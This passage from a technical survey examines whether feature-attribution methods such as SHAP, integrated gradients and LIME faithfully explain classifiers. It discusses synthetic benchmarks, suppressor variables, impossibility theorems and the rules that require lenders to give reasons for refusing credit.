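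Jang and colleagues had given TimeX++ a CPD of 0.000 on the same data set. Cancellation cannot explain this conflict, because the cumulative change is never smaller than the net change. A CPD of zero means that removing the selected points had no effect on the predictions at any stage. The two studies used different classifiers, a GRU and a transformer, and different versions of TimeX++. Computing both scores on the same classifier and explanations would show whether TimeX++ fails on the GRU or one of the comparisons was faulty.

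## Synthetic images whose classes follow linear and non-linear rules

The earlier cases differ in their data, tasks and networks, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of non-linearity on an explanation. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) kept the task format fixed and compared one linear rule for separating the classes with three non-linear ones. Under some non-linear rules, an edge filter that ignores the classifier found the planted shapes better than nearly every explanation method. This result does not settle how faithful the explanations were, because a classifier can improve its predictions using pixels that carry no information about the class by themselves.

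### The images and the rules

Each image has 64 by 64 grey pixels and contains a T or an L made of four square blocks, like the pieces in the game Tetris. Under three of the four rules, the image is a weighted sum of the shape $a$ and a background $\eta$, scaled to the same total strength:

$$x = \alpha a + (1-\alpha)\eta.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how visible the shape is. The rules are:

- **Linear:** class 0 has a T near the top left, and class 1 has an L near the bottom right.
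- **Multiplicative:** the shapes and positions are the same, but $x = (1-\alpha a)\eta$. The shape changes how widely a pixel's values vary. If the background is positive as often as negative, it leaves their average at zero, so a linear classifier cannot detect it.
- **Shifted and rotated:** a smaller T or L appears at a random position, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** both shapes appear at fixed positions, and each either brightens or darkens the background. The class is 0 if both do the same and 1 if they differ.

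The backgrounds are independent Gaussian noise, smoothed noise (in which neighbouring pixels have similar values) and ImageNet photographs. This gives 12 data sets of 40,000 images each. Clark and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network on each, plus a logistic regression for the linear rule, and chose $\alpha$ so that the classifiers were at least 80% accurate. The table gives $\alpha$ and the test accuracy for the two kinds of noise.

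| Rule | $\alpha$, independent noise | Perceptron | Convolutional | $\alpha$, smoothed noise | Perceptron | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 87.9% | 90.1% | 0.02 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 85.8% | 100.0% | 0.04 | 89.2% | 98.5% |
| Shifted and rotated | 0.575 | 88.9% | 100.0% | 0.375 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

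The rules therefore differ in how visible the shapes are, as well as in linearity. By the formula above, a shape pixel in independent noise is about an eighth as strong as the noise under the linear rule, and about ten times as strong as the noise when the shape is shifted and rotated. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their shifted shapes stand out more than objects usually do in real images.

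### Explanations against edge filters

The study tested sixteen explanation methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and several versions of SHAP. Four baselines ignore the classifier: a random map, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace filters, which highlight edges.

One of the scores, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls on the set $G$ of shape pixels:

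$$\text{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} |r_i|}{\sum_i |r_i|}.$$

Under the linear and multiplicative rules, $G$ covers both positions, since the absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other. A network may need only part of a shape, and leaving the rest out of an explanation does not lower its score. A random map scores, on average, the share of pixels in $G$, which is at least 12.5% for the fixed shapes but can be as low as about 1.6% for the smaller shifted ones. Raw scores are therefore not comparable between rules. Another score, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how far the attribution would have to move to be spread evenly over the shape.

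No method did best across all the rules. Scores varied more under the non-linear rules than under the linear one, and most methods recovered the multiplicative shapes better than the shifted ones. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every explanation method under the shifted and XOR rules. With shifted shapes on smoothed noise, explanations of the convolutional network scored much better than those of the perceptron, although the two networks were almost equally accurate.

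LIME failed on the full-size images but did better on a version with 8 by 8 pixels. If each pixel counts as a feature, LIME had to estimate 4,096 coefficients for the full-size images and 64 for the smaller ones, so its failure may have more to do with the number of features than with non-linearity.

An edge filter produces the same map whichever network is being explained, so it can match what a network does only by luck. Its high scores show that a method can recover the planted shape without being faithful to the network. The scores are high partly because these shapes have sharp outlines. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) also used brain scans with artificial lesions, which have softer outlines. The task for a convolutional network was to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones.

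| | Attribution inside lesions (high is good) | Earth mover's distance (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10.6% | 0.101 |
| DeepLift | 10.3% | 0.103 |
| Gradient | 6.7% | 0.124 |
| Sobel filter | 5.0% | 0.137 |
| Laplace filter | 4.4% | 0.131 |
| LIME | 2.9% | 0.171 |

Here most explanation methods beat the edge filters, although even integrated gradients put almost 90% of its attribution outside the lesions.

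### Suppressor variables

In XAI-TRIS, most methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, which are features that have no statistical association with the class but help a classifier remove noise from features that do. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The class $z$ is 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is noise, here with a standard deviation of 1:

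$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is 84% accurate, and one that uses only $x_2$ is at chance, 50%. The best linear classifier subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ and is always right. It gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight on $x_1$, although $x_2$ alone carries no information about the class. If the noise in the two features is only partly shared, the weight on the suppressor, $x_2$, can be more than twice as large in magnitude as the weight on the informative feature, $x_1$.

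With zero as the baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give attributions of 4 and −3 at the input $(4, 3)$. These attributions describe the linear classifier exactly, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that high values of $x_2$ are typical of the other class.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading, and an explanation would then highlight age.

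Background pixels can play the same role in an image. In smoothed noise, a pixel just outside the shape has nearly the same noise as one just inside it, so a classifier can subtract one from the other. The accuracy figures suggest the classifiers did this. Under the linear rule, logistic regression was 89.7% accurate on independent noise and 100% accurate on smoothed noise, even though the shape was fainter there. If so, a faithful explanation should highlight some of the background, which importance mass accuracy would count as an error.

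Gjølbye and colleagues extend the example to an XOR-like rule. The class is the sign of $s_1s_2$, and the classifier receives $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and the noise $x_3 = d$. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ recovers $s_1s_2$ exactly, and its gradient is

$$(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2).$$

Whenever $s_1$ and $s_2$ have opposite signs, $|s_1 - s_2|$ is larger than either of them. The suppressor therefore has the largest gradient of the three features for every input in the negative class.

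### Truth to the model and truth to the data

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation should give importance only to features that have a statistical association with the class. People use explanations to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, discover new relationships, or decide what to change in the world, and highlighting suppressors misleads them in all three tasks. For example, a non-zero weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model may mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature. They also object that removal tests give higher scores to explanations that highlight suppressors.

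The opposing view is that an explanation should describe what the classifier does. Sarpong and Commey define fidelity this way, and the classifier above does use $x_2$. If an explanation gave $x_2$ an attribution of zero at $(4,3)$, a reader would expect the output to stay the same when $x_2$ rose from 3 to 5, but it would fall from 1 to −1.

The two sides are largely answering different questions, as the two-feature example makes clear:

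| Question | Measurement | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the output change if only this value rises by 1? | Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| How much accuracy does the classifier lose without it? | Removal test | 50 points | 16 points |
| How accurately does it predict the class by itself? | Single-feature classifier | 84% | 50% |
| Does it vary with the output? | Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

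Retraining does not change the removal result here, since the best classifier without $x_2$ is still only 84% accurate. The covariance in the last row is the basis of Pattern, a method that Haufe and colleagues favour because it assigns zero to the suppressor.

Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the noise increases at its source, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and the output does not change. If only the measured value of $x_2$ rises, perhaps because a sensor is faulty, the output falls. Fidelity tests normally alter only the measured value. This is a legitimate way to study the classifier, but it does not predict what would happen if someone changed the cause of the measurement.

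Requiring an association with the class also causes a problem under the XOR rule, because the criterion would exclude the pixels that define the class if it were applied to one feature at a time. Each shape is bright half of the time in both classes, so a single shape pixel gives no information about the class. XAI-TRIS avoids this by also accepting features that are linked to the class "by construction". Testing pairs of features does not solve the problem in general, because a suppressor also becomes informative once the other feature is known. Distinguishing suppressors from features that define the class requires knowing how the data arose, which experimenters know for synthetic images but users rarely know for real data.

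In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of Shapley values and argue that the choice between them depends on the application. One version breaks the dependence between absent and present features, which suits a question about a credit model. The other takes the expected output given the present features, which suits a search for biological relationships.

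The second version does not exclude suppressors either. In the example, the expected output is $\tanh(x_1)$ if only $x_1$ is known and 0 if only $x_2$ is known. At $(-2,-3)$, where the class is 1, the Shapley values are therefore 0.02 for $x_1$ and 0.98 for $x_2$. The suppressor $x_2$ gets the larger value because the informative feature $x_1$ alone indicates the wrong class, and adding $x_2$ corrects it.

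### Removing suppressors from an explanation

Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, which starts from a linear surrogate such as LIME's and replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the surrogate's output, divided by the variance of that output. It computes both on training examples weighted by their closeness to the input. In XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal recovered the XOR and shifted shapes better than the other explanation methods, though edge filters matched or beat it for shifted shapes on smoothed noise. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in the XOR task, the other methods got worse and PatternLocal stayed stable. This is good evidence that correlated backgrounds cause the other methods' lower scores.

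The results have two limitations. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods' settings against the known shapes, which a user with real data could not do. On the brain scans, PatternLocal put only 3.1% of its attribution inside the lesions. Counting only attributions above 0.9 raised this share to 17.3%, but integrated gradients reached 46.2% under the same rule, with very large variation between scans.

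To derive a value of zero for the suppressor, Gjølbye and colleagues also assume that the weighting leaves the covariances unchanged, which is true only for a very wide kernel. Suppose $z$ in the two-feature example is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, PatternLocal gives $x_1$ two thirds and the suppressor minus one third. As the kernel narrows, these values approach one half and minus one half, so the suppressor again counts as much as the informative feature.

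### Watermarks and designed networks

The difference between the model and the data cannot explain every failure. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each class had it. The network trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. The second network's AUROC hardly changed between test sets.

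The explanations barely differed between these networks. Across five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average attribution for both. Across all the networks, whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, but whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3% when just these two were compared.

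Part of the effect comes from brightness, because the watermark makes pixels brighter and integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel value when the baseline is zero. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that bright pixels had low values, integrated gradients gave the watermark less attribution instead of more. They also used absolute attributions, which discard the direction of each pixel's effect. A more direct test of fidelity would compare the attribution on each watermark with how much removing the watermark changes the network's output.

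Another approach is to design the network as well as the data. *AttributionLab* (2023) recommends this because a trained network can reach perfect accuracy without learning the intended rule. *XAI-Units* (2025) compares explanations with known attributions for small handcrafted networks, but acknowledges that the results may not carry over to trained ones. Handcrafting also does not settle how to divide credit between the inputs in an interaction such as $x_1x_2$.

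Benchmarks with trained networks require more assumptions. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and uses different backgrounds for training and testing, which makes it harder for a network to rely on the background. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) combines XAI-TRIS, the artificial lesions and a linear suppressor task in one platform, whose scores mainly measure how true explanations are to the data.

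### Overlap with tumours

For real medical images, researchers usually use an expert's outline of the tumour in place of a planted shape. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether increasing an explanation's overlap with such outlines also improves its fidelity. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, covering three types of tumour, and explained ResNet-50 networks with Grad-CAM.

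The experiment compared ordinary training with a method that also rewards consistent explanations, meaning that when a scan is flipped or cropped, its Grad-CAM map should change in the same way. The training did not use the tumour outlines. The pointing-game score in the table is the share of scans whose highest-ranked pixel lies inside the tumour. IROF is a removal test that deletes whole regions of the image.

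| | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game (high is good) | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Attribution inside the tumour (high is good) | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (high is good) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of overlap improved. Of the fidelity scores, insertion improved and deletion got worse, but this was reversed for meningiomas, one of the three types.

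An explanation with low overlap can still be correct. For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, but the highest-ranked pixel was inside the tumour in only 7% of scans for one network and 13% for the other. Earlier work had found that one can predict the tumour type in this data set from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain the scan shows.

The study gives good reason not to treat overlap as a measure of fidelity, but it cannot establish that fidelity stayed the same. The insertion and deletion areas each differed by 0.05, which is less than the variation between groups of patients, and Akter and colleagues used only one random seed. The scores also come from two different networks, and Edin and colleagues showed for text that the best removal score any explanation could achieve can differ between networks.

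## A proof that attributions can fail to reveal a classifier's behaviour

When an explanation does badly in an experiment, the fault may lie with the test, the data or the network. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by using a mathematical proof. For some questions about how a classifier behaves near an input, it proves that no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, even when their values are computed exactly.

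### Equal attributions, different behaviour

AND, OR and XOR illustrate the problem. The input is $(1,1)$, the reference input is $(0,0)$, and a user wants to know whether switching off one feature would change the output.

| Function | Shapley values | Output at $(1,1)$ | One feature off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½, ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
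| Always 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For AND, a feature adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, ½. For OR, it adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, which also averages to ½. For XOR, the two effects are 1 and −1, which average to 0. The Shapley values are therefore the same for AND and OR, and the same for XOR and a function that ignores its input. Linear surrogates with a wide kernel also fail to distinguish the functions in each pair.

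Any method would give the same values as the Shapley formula here if it treats interchangeable features alike and its values add up to the change in output from $(0,0)$. The two features are interchangeable in all four functions, so each must get half of that change. The change is 1 for AND and OR and 0 for the other two, so each feature gets $1/2$ or 0 respectively. Occlusion scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can differ between AND, OR and XOR, and the user can answer their question exactly from them.

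### Completeness and linearity

The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. The first is completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the change in output from the reference input $x'$. If there are many reference inputs, the average output over them replaces $f(x')$.

The second property is linearity, which usually means that the attributions of a sum of models are the sums of their attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues need this only for additive functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, where each part depends on a single feature. Feature $i$ must then receive the attribution that it would get from $f_i$ alone. Together with completeness, this leaves only one possible answer for an additive function:

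$$r_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i).$$

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME and SmoothGrad do not, so the theorem says nothing about them.

### The theorem as a test between two hypotheses

Suppose a user wants to decide whether the output rises or falls as feature 1 increases in a small neighbourhood of $x$. The user applies some rule to the attributions, such as "answer 'rises' if $r_1$ is positive". The rule may be randomised.

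The sensitivity of the rule is its lowest probability of answering "rises" over all the functions in the model class that do rise. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" over all those that fall. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that if the method is complete and linear and the model class is rich enough, every rule satisfies

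$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A class is rich enough if it contains functions that show either behaviour near $x$ and have whatever slopes one likes further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Two tiny ReLU networks with one non-negative input are enough for an example:

$$f_A(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}x + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5), \qquad f_B(x) = x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5).$$

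$f_A$ and $f_B$ both output 0 at the reference input 0 and 1 at the input 2, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 for both. Above 1.5, however, $f_A$ has a slope of 1 and $f_B$ a slope of −1, so raising the input from 2 to 2.4 increases $f_A$ to 1.4 and decreases $f_B$ to 0.6. Since the attributions are identical, a rule that uses them to predict the change outputs "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both functions. It is therefore right with probability $p$ for $f_A$ and $1-p$ for $f_B$.

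The general proof also keeps each function's behaviour near $x$ fixed and adjusts the slopes outside the neighbourhood until the attributions take any chosen values. With several features, linearity allows a separate adjustment for each one. With many reference inputs, the slopes must produce the right average output over all of them.

Neither $f_A$ nor $f_B$ contains an interaction, so attributions fail for them for a different reason than for AND and OR. A complete attribution accounts for the whole change in output between the reference and the input, but the question concerns only the last part of the path from the reference to the input.

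### Experiments on trained networks

The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues used attributions to decide between hypotheses about how trained networks behave. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the decision threshold varies. Random guessing follows the diagonal, which has an area of 0.5 under it.

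The curves for the complete and linear methods were close to the diagonal, which is good evidence that the problem also affects functions that were not designed to cause it. But the paper does not give the areas under the curves, so it is hard to say how much better than guessing these methods were.

Exact Shapley values can also mislead about a single prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses such cases for classification and regression. A function of two on/off features shows how. It outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is on. When $x_1$ is off, it outputs 2 if $x_2$ is on and −2 if $x_2$ is off. If absent features are averaged over all four equally likely inputs, the Shapley values at $(1,1)$ are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Yet at that input, switching off $x_2$ alone does not change the output, while switching off $x_1$ alone raises it from 1 to 2.

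The paper concludes that researchers should reassess the main findings of the many publications that rely on the SHAP software. Counterexamples alone do not justify such a broad conclusion, because they do not show how often the error occurs or whether SHAP was poorly suited to the question studied in a given publication.

### What the theorem does not say

The theorem assumes that attribution methods satisfy completeness and linearity, and shows what one cannot infer from their attributions. Two later papers misstate it. According to Sarpong and Commey, it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

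Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that, when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it ranks every feature without ties. Retraining can produce two equally good models that rely on the features in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking has to change between them and is therefore unstable. They found unstable rankings on 68% of 77 public data sets, and propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models. Two networks that rely on different features should receive different explanations, so this instability is not a lack of fidelity.

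The theorem also does not cover simple model classes. For a linear classifier, $r_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so anyone who knows the input and the reference can work out the weight. A limit on curvature helps too. Suppose the slope of a one-feature function changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, and the input lies a distance $D$ above the reference. The average slope between them is $r/D$, and the slope at the input can differ from this average by at most $\beta D/2$:

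$$f'(x) \ge \frac{r}{D} - \frac{\beta D}{2}.$$

With $r = 1$, $D = 2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the slope at the input is at least 0.3, so the output is rising there. This argument does not apply to $f_A$ and $f_B$ because their slopes jump at 1.5.

Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for decision trees. By their definition, SHAP is informative about trees of limited depth but uninformative when depth is unrestricted. The SHAP values at $x$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x$. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite sample of other inputs in tiny leaves and give them arbitrary predictions without changing the SHAP values at $x$. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, which limits how many inputs it can isolate this way.

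Günther and colleagues do not conclude that such explanations are useless. An attribution can still suggest where to look for a bug, and the developer can then test the suggestion. They are concerned about high-stakes uses, where people draw conclusions about other inputs from the explanation alone.

### Asking the classifier directly

Someone who can query the classifier can often answer a precise question without an attribution. One query at $(0,1)$ distinguishes AND from OR, and one at 2.4 distinguishes $f_A$ from $f_B$. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach.

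For some questions, the number of queries needed does not depend on the number of features. Suppose the user wants to know what proportion of a certain kind of random edit would change the label of a text. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating this to within $\epsilon$ with 95% confidence takes at most

$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2\epsilon^2}$$

queries, which is 738 for an error of five percentage points and 18,445 for one point.

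Querying the classifier has limits too. If one edit in a thousand changes the label, it takes about 3,000 random edits for a 95% chance of finding one, and finding none does not rule out rarer cases. The edits must also matter to the user. Blanking out half of a program creates the same out-of-distribution problem as it does in a removal test. A person who receives only the explanation cannot query the classifier.

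Other forms of explanation can be guaranteed to be informative. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input with a different label. Günther and colleagues show that it is informative even about very complex functions if no closer input has a different label, because it then establishes that the label is constant in a region around $x$. Without that guarantee, it reveals only the label of one other point. Practical methods search for a nearby counterfactual but generally can't guarantee that it is the nearest.

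### Are additive models enough?

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply that the real limit of SHAP is interactions. They write a function as a sum of effects, one for each set of features, and use the fact that Shapley values divide each effect equally among the members of its set:

$$r_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\tilde f_S}{|S|}.$$

At $(1,1)$, AND has only a joint effect of 1, which is split equally between the two features, so each receives ½. OR has individual effects of 1 and 1 and a joint effect of −1, so each feature receives $1 - ½ = ½$. XOR has the same individual effects as OR but a joint effect of −2, so each feature receives $1 - 1 = 0$. AND and OR therefore get the same attributions, although their individual and joint effects differ.

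Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of functions if and only if the class contains no interactions. This is consistent with the example of $f_A$ and $f_B$, which have no interactions but receive the same attribution, because the two papers define an explanation differently. Enouen and Liu treat it as a function that gives the Shapley values at every input, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues consider the attributions at a single input. At 2.1, the attributions for $f_A$ and $f_B$ are 1.1 and 0.9, so a user who saw this second explanation could tell the functions apart.

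Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative about additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, even though these models have no feature interactions. They also prove that, for unrestricted trees, SHAP remains uninformative with any finite number of explanations. Knowing that a model is additive therefore helps only if one also knows that the model is fairly simple, or if one has explanations for all inputs.

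Even explanations for all realistic inputs may not reveal how a classifier behaves. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a function on data that lie in a ring. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring. Their version of SHAP combines feature values from different data points, which produces inputs outside the ring, and they chose the function's values there to make the SHAP value zero. Enouen and Liu use the version that averages over absent features given the present ones, so the example does not contradict their theorem.

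They also propose training an additive model on the same data and comparing its accuracy with the network's as a practical check. The last column of the table is for models that allow a limited number of interactions, which for the bird photographs are those within three-by-three blocks of image patches.

| Task | Network | Additive model | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree species from terrain (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
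| Bird species from photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird families from photographs (accuracy) | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |
| Hourly bicycle demand (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |

Enouen and Liu take the large gap for birds as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies the network, though they acknowledge that the gap could also mean additive models are harder to train. A small gap would not be conclusive either, because a network can rely on interactions even when an additive model would do equally well. They also suggest fitting the additive model to the network's outputs instead of the correct labels, which is a more direct test of fidelity.

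### Attributions with interaction terms

If equal division hides interactions, we can report them separately. Faith-SHAP does this by fitting a surrogate with a term for every set of up to $k$ features, using the same weights as KernelSHAP. With $k = 2$, it distinguishes AND, OR and XOR. Enouen and Liu prove that Faith-SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis if and only if the functions contain no interactions among more than $k$ features.

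Attributions that include pairs of features can also fail, even with only three features. Compare a majority vote, which outputs 1 if at least two features are on, with a parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number are on. At $(1,1,1)$, with $(0,0,0)$ as the reference, the regression gives ⅓ for each feature and 0 for each pair for both functions. But switching off any one feature leaves the majority vote at 1 and changes the parity function's output to 0.

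In practice, adding pairs still helps. *shapiq* (2024), which presents a software package for computing such interactions, measures how well explanations of different orders reproduce a model's outputs on subsets of features. In its applications, adding pairs gave a consistent and strong improvement over SHAP. Including every order reproduces the outputs exactly, but capturing even one interaction among many features requires terms that involve that many features. Such explanations soon become too long to read, since a snippet of 50 tokens has 19,600 triples.

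*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) develops interaction terms for integrated gradients. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) explains the change between an input and a counterfactual, and objects to dividing each interaction equally regardless of what the function does between the two points. For example, as $x_1x_2^2$ goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, equal division gives each feature ½, but integrated gradients gives ⅓ to $x_1$ and ⅔ to $x_2$. A better division can make the numbers more meaningful, but completeness and symmetry still force the values to be ½ and ½ for both AND and OR, so an explanation can distinguish them only if it also shows the interaction itself.

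*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) measures how much any list of one number per feature must lose. For every set of features, it compares the change in output when the set is deleted with the sum of the set's attributions, and adds up the errors. For AND at $(1,1)$, the total is

$$|1 - r_1| + |1 - r_2| + |1 - r_1 - r_2| \ge 1,$$

whatever the values of $r_1$ and $r_2$. The paper conjectures that the smallest possible total grows exponentially with the number of features in a product. It makes a similar conjecture for sums of two products when features are inserted instead of deleted, where its fitted curve eventually grows by about 22% with each added feature. But the number of sets doubles each time, so on this curve the average error per set shrinks. The conjecture rules out an attribution that is right about every set of features, but it leaves open the possibility of one that is nearly right about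 most of them.

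## Reasons for refusing credit: fidelity criteria that rank explanations differently

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give them the principal reasons. If a neural network made the decision, the lender can use an attribution method to rank the applicant's features and report the top ones. The reasons must be accurate, but common fidelity criteria can rank the accuracy of two explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for three criteria, then use a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo to examine whether the purpose of an explanation can settle the choice.

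### What lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants a right to the specific reasons for an "adverse action", which includes refusing or revoking credit and changing the terms of existing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires creditors to give the principal reasons. According to a BankersOnline post that quotes the regulation, telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

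According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of these rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and lenders may not leave out a principal reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough.

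One acceptable way to choose the reasons for refusing credit is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. Both methods assume a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor. A neural network with interactions between factors has no such points, so lenders need something like an attribution method.

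Lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit, although the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that this duty applies even if a lender's algorithms prevent it from identifying the reasons accurately. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covered AI models and the sample forms for notices. The CFPB withdrew the first circular in May 2025, and Shanklin and colleagues report that it withdrew the second that year too.

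Amendments to Regulation B that took effect on July 21, 2026 abolished the "effects test" for unintentional discrimination, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the amendments in October. Shanklin and colleagues note that the amendments left the notice requirements and the ban on deliberate discrimination in place.

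Criticism of AI lending continued in November 2026. The Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) covers a complaint by the group Better Markets that guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

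### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how the output will change when the input does. Let $I$ be a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses. Infidelity is the expected squared gap between the predicted and the observed change:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i r_i I_i - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

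Lower infidelity is better, but which attribution scores best depends on the choice of $I$. For AND at $(1,1)$, switching off either feature or both lowers the output by 1. If $I$ switches off one feature at a time, the attribution $(1,1)$ has an infidelity of 0 and $(½,½)$ has an infidelity of 0.25. If $I$ switches off both together, $(½,½)$ has an infidelity of 0 and $(1,1)$ has an infidelity of 1.

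Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient, occlusion and Shapley values each minimise infidelity for some choice of $I$. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that such methods approximate the classifier in different neighbourhoods. Yeh and colleagues also derive new methods by choosing other changes. One method based on removing square patches had an infidelity of 2.27 on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.78 for KernelSHAP and 16.03 for integrated gradients. They acknowledge that this is expected, because the test also removed square patches.

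Their experiment with people is more independent. They trained two networks on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, so that one relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from an explanation whether a network used the picture or the caption.

| | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
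| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Method that minimises infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%, so only the last method clearly helped. But the researchers had defined $I$ as removing the left or right half of the image, which held either the picture or the caption, so the winning explanation was tailored to the question the participants had to answer. This is a good reason to match the changes to the user's question, but weak evidence for infidelity with any other choice of $I$.

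### Three criteria with three different winners

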